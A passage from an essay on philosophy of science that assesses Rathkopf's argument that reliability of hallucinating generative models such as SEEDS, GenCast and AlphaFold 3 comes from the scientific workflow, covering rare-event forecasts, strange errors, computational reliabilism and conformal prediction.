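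Parker thinks a case can be made for trusting ensemble probabilities for weather but not for long-term climate, where nobody can compare many past forecasts with their outcomes. Li and colleagues hope their method will also help produce large ensembles of climate projections, but the second safeguard would be much weaker there.

### Why rare events are the hard case

Rathkopf adds the condition that hallucinations must be neither too common nor too correlated. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows why correlation matters. Suppose 5% of the ensemble members are hallucinations and the other 95% show an extreme heat event with its true probability, p. If all the hallucinations show the event, the forecast probability is 0.95p + 0.05. If they err in many different directions and only one in ten shows the event, the forecast probability is 0.95p + 0.005.

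| True probability | Forecast if all hallucinations show the event | Forecast if one in ten does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 33.5% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% |

The 30% forecast is still useful in either case. The 1% forecast becomes about six times too high if all the errors are in the same direction. If a city's precautions cost 2% of the damage they would prevent, they are worth taking only when the probability is above 2%, so the error would lead the city to take precautions that aren't worth their cost. The first safeguard is therefore weakest for rare events, which are the main reason for building something like SEEDS. Generating more members doesn't help, because it reduces sampling error but not the share of false members.

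Validation can catch the larger errors. In a bell curve, about 0.135% of values are more than three standard deviations above the mean. If 5% of members wrongly showed such an event, the expected Brier score would be almost three times that of a perfect forecast. SEEDS scored slightly better than full GEFS on such extremes, so its false members can't have been both nearly that common and that correlated across the test year.

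But a much smaller rate would be hard to detect. If 0.1% of members wrongly showed the event, the forecast probability would rise from 0.135% to about 0.235%, while the expected Brier score would worsen by less than 0.1%. Forecasters could correct a stable excess of false alarms as they would any other bias, but they would need many past cases to measure it. An event with a 1% chance of happening each day happens only three or four times a year in any one place.

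### GenCast, the earlier case

In April 2025 Rathkopf used a different model as an example, GenCast from Google DeepMind. GenCast starts from the two most recent states of the weather and doesn't need physics-based forecasts as seeds. It generates the state 12 hours later with a diffusion model, and repeats this until the forecast reaches 15 days.

In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) compared a 50-member GenCast ensemble with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of quantity, altitude and lead time. Because the Brier score is a poor guide to decisions people make at low probabilities, the team also measured how useful the forecasts would be at different ratios of the cost of precautions to the loss from being unprepared. GenCast's forecasts were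 more useful too, including for extreme heat and wind that a given place sees about once in seven years.

Rathkopf put particular weight on the spread-skill ratio, which is the typical difference between the ensemble's members and their average, divided by the typical error of that average. If the members usually differ from their average by two degrees and the average is usually wrong by two degrees, the ratio is 1. If the average is instead usually wrong by four degrees, the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. GenCast's ratio was very close to 1, usually just below.

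This supports the claim that GenCast's uncertainty is about right on average, but not Rathkopf's further claim, made in 2025, that hallucinations stand out because they differ from run to run. All the members of an ensemble could share a false detail, and an outlier could be right. For example, any forecast as hot as Lisbon's heatwave would have been an outlier in the GEFS ensemble.

Rathkopf also wrote that GenCast's training included penalties for breaking physical constraints. The GenCast paper describes no such penalty. Price and colleagues trained the model to minimize squared error, weighted by noise level, weather variable and grid cell area. Physics does shape the training data, because ERA5 comes partly from a physics-based model, as Rathkopf noted. But a model trained on physically consistent examples can still produce inconsistent output, as Aithal and colleagues' doubled shapes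 illustrate.

Price and colleagues made a comparison that bears on whether forecasters could avoid hallucination by avoiding generative models. They trained a version of GenCast with nearly the same network but without diffusion, and made an ensemble by slightly disturbing its starting conditions. Its maps were blurry, the ensembles were overconfident, and GenCast had a better CRPS on 99% of the targets. The sampling that can add invented detail to GenCast's forecasts also seems to make them realistic and to give a good estimate of their uncertainty.

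### Newer tests of physical consistency

Li and colleagues hoped in 2024 that better tests of physical consistency would soon appear, and several now have. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) measures how much further a model departs from hydrostatic balance than a reference dataset does. It gives almost the same example as Rathkopf, a jump in temperature without a matching increase in thickness. It also tests geostrophic balance, the approximate balance in large-scale winds outside the tropics between the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation.

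Some results are encouraging. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that three AI models, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, were about as close to geostrophic balance as ERA5 once the researchers had smoothed ERA5 to match the models' lower level of detail. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) compared 30-day forecasts from two versions of a model. Both were broadly in balance, but the balance was less stable in the version whose training did not enforce consistency between quantities.

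Forecasters could apply such tests to each member and discard the ones that fail. Unlike a filter based on the density of the training data, this method would keep a member that shows unprecedented but possible weather. It would still miss some hallucinations. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), which applies four physical tests to the regional model Bris, says that these tests are not a complete check.

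### Record-breaking weather and hurricanes

Rathkopf acknowledges that validation on past weather has limits. The obvious worry is that models may fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data, and studies of this seem to disagree. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast and two other AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke the local records of 1979–2017. The models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and did worse on more extreme events. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a built-in difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

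*Beyond the record* objects that this pattern would appear even if the models could extrapolate well. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41. The best single forecast is 40. The record falls only if the high is 42, so anyone who looks only at record-breaking days will always find the forecast two degrees too low, even though nothing was wrong with it.

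*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise traces the conflicting results to differences in how researchers test the models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them and found that GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, beat ECMWF's physics-based model in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

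The most relevant evidence for Rathkopf comes from models that give probabilities themselves. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that these models missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's ensemble and that their probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated. If many of their ensemble members had wrongly shown extreme heat, those probabilities would have been too high. The result covers heat over land and doesn't show that each member was physically coherent.

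Forecasters already rely on AI models when lives are at stake. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A newer Google DeepMind model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the DeepMind model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the Florida Panhandle, where it struck in October 2026. Conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana.

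One storm is little evidence of a model's reliability, but forecasters find out within days whether a predicted track was right, and they can compare it with other models' predictions before they issue a warning. They build up a record of right and wrong predictions much more slowly for heatwaves that a city sees once in a century.

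## Why Rathkopf judges the workflow instead of the model

The models in both of Rathkopf's case studies still hallucinate. AlphaFold 3 predicts folded structures for some disordered regions, and any single SEEDS map could show impossible weather. Rathkopf thinks more training will not solve the problem, so he looks for reliability in the workflow.

### Can training remove the errors?

Rathkopf gives two arguments that a generative model can't avoid hallucinating altogether. The first is that its training examples are too few to determine the right answer everywhere. A chain of 100 amino acids can have any of 20^100, or about 10^130, sequences, while a protein model may train on a few hundred thousand examples, so it will often have to guess and will sometimes guess wrong. The second argument is geometric. Real cases tend to lie in separate clusters within a much larger space of possible outputs,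 and a model that passes smoothly from one cluster to another will sometimes produce something from the gap between them, as Aithal and colleagues' small models did.

The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because the number of cases matters less than whether they follow a pattern that a model can learn from a small sample. There are also 10^130 ways to pick two whole numbers of up to 65 digits, yet a few lines of code can add every pair correctly. Many proteins follow a learnable pattern too. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, cite the explanation that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because scientists already have an essentially complete library of the shapes of single domains, the parts of proteins that fold on their own. A new sequence will therefore usually fold into a familiar shape.

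The geometric argument gives a reason to expect some bad samples, but not to expect many. A model that goes wrong once in a million outputs has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a million uses, yet that error rate would be good enough for most purposes. The argument also assumes that the system delivers every sample. A system that can abstain from answering can hold back doubtful samples, though it also holds back some good ones, as Aithal and colleagues' filter did.

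Results from 2025 are mixed. The CASP16 assessment suggests that gross errors in single protein domains are already very rare, and a low pLDDT score works as a form of abstention. But Gopalan and Narayanan's results suggest that AlphaFold 3 sometimes gives high scores to invented structure. It is reasonable to expect some hallucinations to remain, but not to assume that they must remain common. Rathkopf needs only the claim that some will remain, because scientists have to deal with whatever errors their current models make.

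### Strange errors

Before Rathkopf turned to the workflow, he and his colleague Bert Heinrichs asked in 2023 what could make the technology itself trustworthy, setting aside the social arrangements that manage it. They imagined an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and considers a patient eligible for chemotherapy. A medical AI that is right in 990 of 1,000 cases disagrees. A reliabilist who only counts errors has to say that the AI's verdict is better justified. If the two err independently, the AI is right in about 84% of their disagreements.

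Rathkopf and Heinrichs objected that such a count leaves out what the errors are like. They used the philosopher Paul Humphreys's example of Roger, a man who labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks a mistake like that should make people doubt whether Roger's other beliefs about cubes are justified.

They defined a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that people who knew the truth would find radically wrong. In one case, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors are hard to anticipate because a network may treat two things as similar that people consider far apart.

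The chemotherapy case doesn't illustrate this well because it has only two possible answers, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubted that a mistake can be radical when there are so few. The error count can mislead there for a simpler reason. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 patients had a rare tumour, and all ten of the AI's errors were among them. The AI's accuracy for patients with that tumour is only 17%, even though it is 99% across all the patients. The doctor needs to know when the AI goes wrong, which is the kind of knowledge Rathkopf later made central.

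Roger is a better example, and an idea related to reliabilism helps explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a condition called safety, which philosophers usually take to mean that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong. If an unnoticeable change to a picture would have produced a wildly wrong label, even a correct label could easily have been wrong, and counting errors on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal this.

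Humphreys suggested accepting a model as reliable only if its output would stay within some limit of the truth for every input, measured on a similarity scale that the field agrees on. Rathkopf and Heinrichs replied that nobody can test every input, and that the rule might exclude a very accurate model in favour of a less accurate one with less extreme errors. They thought researchers would have to accept strange errors unless someone developed a theory of what triggers them.

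*The strangest error*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that nobody can have such a theory, because it would have to predict a model's errors without running the model. This would require a justified general principle for telling which patterns in past data will continue, and philosophers since David Hume have looked for one without success. The argument works against a theory that predicts exactly which errors will occur, but hospitals can manage with much less precise knowledge. If a model invents fractures mainly on underexposed scans, staff can retake those scans, even though they can't predict which ones the model would have misread.

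A workflow can also deal with Roger's mistakes by having a colleague check his labels and reject any that don't name a geometric shape. Roger makes as many mistakes as before, but the label "hippopotamus" never reaches the results. The colleague would miss a cube labelled as a pyramid, so the check works best on obviously absurd errors. Hallucinations in science are often plausible, which makes them harder to catch this way.

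### Durán's reliability indicators

Rathkopf's view is closest to computational reliabilism, which the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for opaque computer simulations. On this view, a belief based on a computer's output is justified if a reliable computation produced the output, even if nobody can follow the computation. Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and calls an algorithm reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators.

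Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, groups these indicators under technical performance, which includes accuracy and robustness; scientific practice, which covers how well the algorithm implements the relevant concepts and theories; and social acceptance, which comes from debate, replication and trials. One of his examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. The developers of a neural network claimed it could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. But the network implemented no concept of criminality and had no connection to research on the causes of crime, so Durán thinks the accuracy figure was the wrong reason to trust it.

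Durán also defends reliabilism against Humphreys's worry about rare but serious errors. He traces such errors to indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a system for monitoring prescriptions wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because it counted her pets' medicines as hers, and nobody had checked whether it could tell her medicines from theirs.

When an error seems random, Rathkopf suggests running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it was a freak event, users can keep trusting the algorithm. By this test, AlphaFold 3's repeated false folds are systematic. The test is less useful for SEEDS, which starts from new noise each time. SEEDS could produce a different impossible map in every run, so no single error would recur even if its tendency to make such errors were stable.

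Durán already looks beyond the model, counting the wider scientific and social setting as part of the process, and Rathkopf describes his own view as largely aligned with computational reliabilism. Rathkopf's cases add an account of how a workflow treats individual outputs. Most of Durán's indicators give reasons to trust an algorithm in general, whereas a biologist can use a pLDDT score to identify which part of a particular structure to distrust.

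### Is the workflow just another track record?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, objects to brute inductivism partly because developers often produce several models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. Because the models are opaque, nobody can inspect them and choose the one that has learned the right pattern. Test data may also contain too few unusual cases. Values above 10 or below -10 practically never occur in a standard bell curve, but they make up about 6% of a standard Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. Users of a model for such data will keep meeting cases far more extreme than any in the test, however large the test is.

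Rathkopf replies that workflows also use independent knowledge of the target, such as chemistry or the physics of the atmosphere. This is only partly convincing, because scientists also rely on track records when they trust these workflows. Biologists trust pLDDT largely because high scores have usually gone with accurate structures, and forecasters trust an ensemble's probabilities because earlier ones matched the weather. The network that produces pLDDT is also as opaque as the one that produces the structures.

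Still, a workflow can make the induction less brute. Researchers can test whether low scores indicate disordered regions, repeat the test on different kinds of protein, and tell users where the scores fail. Duede's objection then applies to a narrower claim, which is easier to check than the claim that the model is generally good.

### Discovery and justification

Duede (2022) also argues, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, that opacity often doesn't matter, because scientists can use a model to find an idea and then justify it by other means. The paper describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified which measurements mattered most,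 formulated a conjecture, corrected it after finding counterexamples, and proved the result with a proof that doesn't depend on the network.

His other example is a network that predicts where aftershocks will occur. It ranked a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't 85% of the time, versus 58% for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress, that explained most of its predictions. They could then improve the theory and test it in the usual way.

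Rathkopf reads Duede as saying that AI is fundamentally a tool for discovery and that its outputs become candidates for belief only after later tests. He objects that people reasonably rely on some outputs before anyone has tested them. OpenSnow, a forecasting service for skiers, uses GenCast to help people decide whether to go into the backcountry. They need a justified forecast before they leave, so they can't wait to see whether it snows.

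This is right about forecasts, but Duede's claim is narrower than Rathkopf suggests. Duede accepts that scientists sometimes treat a model's outputs as findings in their own right, and gives protein folding as an example. He thinks opacity is a problem in those cases because, at present, only transparency could justify the outputs. So the two agree that AlphaFold's predictions need justifying, but disagree about whether anything other than transparency, such as Rathkopf's workflow, can justify them.

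### Knowing when a model fails

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) lists the opacity of errors as one of three challenges to Durán's approach. Rathkopf presents this objection as a dilemma for reliabilists. Explaining why a model makes its errors requires the kind of insight that opacity rules out, but without an explanation, reliabilists can offer only weak assurance that the model will work next time.

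Rathkopf proposes a third option, which is that researchers can learn when errors occur without learning what causes them. A biologist who sees a low pLDDT score knows not to trust that part of the structure, and doesn't need to know how the network generated it. This is a good answer to the dilemma as long as the warning signs keep working on new cases, which is hard to predict if nobody knows why they work.

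SEEDS doesn't clearly meet even this demand. Li and colleagues compared its performance at different lead times, so forecasters have some idea of when the ensemble as a whole is useful. But nobody has shown which weather conditions make impossible members more likely. Rathkopf's argument about SEEDS relies instead on knowing that false members are too few and too varied to distort the forecast much. This may be enough for common events. His third option therefore describes AlphaFold 3 better than SEEDS, unless "when errors occur" refers to errors in the final probabilities rather than hallucinations.

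### Which workflow is the reliable one?

Reliabilism implies that a user of a reliable workflow need not know that it is reliable. A biologist can learn the shape of a protein from AlphaFold 3 without reading any of the tests, but must follow the rules for reading the output. Someone who ignores the confidence colours and believes every helix is using the same model in a different, less reliable workflow.

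Philosophers call a more general version of this difficulty the generality problem. Every belief comes from a process that can be described in many ways, and the kinds of process described can differ in reliability. Suppose a biologist believes a high-scoring prediction for FapC, one of the amyloid proteins on which AlphaFold 3 did badly. The process can be described as using AlphaFold 3 on a protein, which usually works well, or as using it on a mostly disordered protein, where its confidence scores are less dependable. Whether the belief counts as justified seems to depend on which description is right.

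Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not determine the range of cases for which a model is reliable. They mention a climate model component that lost its accuracy when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees beyond its training data. Whether the component was reliable depends on how its use is described.

A sensible rule would be to use the narrowest description of the workflow that researchers have tested and users can recognize. The workflow would then include the warming limit and a warning about mostly disordered proteins. The description can't just be as narrow as possible, because a process that covers only one prediction is either 100% or 0% reliable. Even the sensible rule doesn't help much with a protein that nobody yet knows to be disordered. Rathkopf cites a solution proposed by the philosopher Jack Lyons but doesn't discuss it. Rathkopf's view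 needs a solution more than most, because adding a single check to a workflow can change its reliability.

### How much must scientists already know?

Rathkopf thinks workflows like these depend on mature knowledge of the target. AlphaFold 3's developers had a large archive of experimental structures, and weather forecasters have both physical theory and decades of observations. Andrews (2025) argues more generally in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning can't support any inference without theoretical or conceptual resources. In 2025 Rathkopf concluded from this dependence that funders would be unwise to move money from theory and experiments to AI.

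Rathkopf's answer to the original problem is limited because scientists most want help at the edge of what they know, where they have the least to build checks from.

Some statistical methods need less theory. Conformal prediction, for example, works however opaque the model is. Researchers might take 99 past cases where they know the truth and rank the model's errors by size. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error. A range extending that far on either side of the new prediction therefore has a 95% chance of containing the truth.

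The guarantee holds only on average, though. If 5% of cases are of an unfamiliar kind, the method could fail on every one of them and still reach 95% overall. It also needs past cases with known answers, and it gives no guarantee if the new cases come from a different source. So the method replaces some of the theory Rathkopf asks for, but not the observations.

Brain imaging is a harder test, because scientists know much less about how the brain represents a scene than about how air moves. *Phantom Evidence* warns that a face in a reconstructed picture may come from the model, so a researcher who takes it as evidence that the person saw a face may have a false positive. Scrambled recordings can show how often this happens. If 20 of 100 scrambled recordings also produce a face, a face from the real recording is weak evidence. This control requires little theory of the brain, which suggests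 that good experimental design can sometimes make up for limited knowledge. The control gives the rate of false positives but doesn't show which pictures are false.

### Mathematics and general-purpose models

In the 2025 version, Rathkopf excluded pure mathematics because his analysis concerns models of things that scientists investigate empirically. Duede's knot example shows one reason to treat mathematics separately. Once mathematicians have a proof, they can check it step by step, so the reliability of the model that suggested the theorem no longer matters.

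Rathkopf left open whether general-purpose models could become reliable in science. Checks are easier to build around a model with one task, but he thought models might correct one another as competing scientists do. His example was Virtual Labs, a system in which some language models propose hypotheses and others criticize them. The system then passes the improved hypotheses to specialized tools such as AlphaFold, and human researchers test the predictions in the laboratory.

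Mutual criticism can succeed only if the critics can identify better work. Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output, and a group of critics with this bias could agree on a poor hypothesis and reject a good one. Mutual criticism could still succeed, since the critics can be different models from the one that proposed the hypothesis. But the bias is a reason to test the critics separately, for example by giving them pairs of hypotheses for which laboratory results have already shown which is right.
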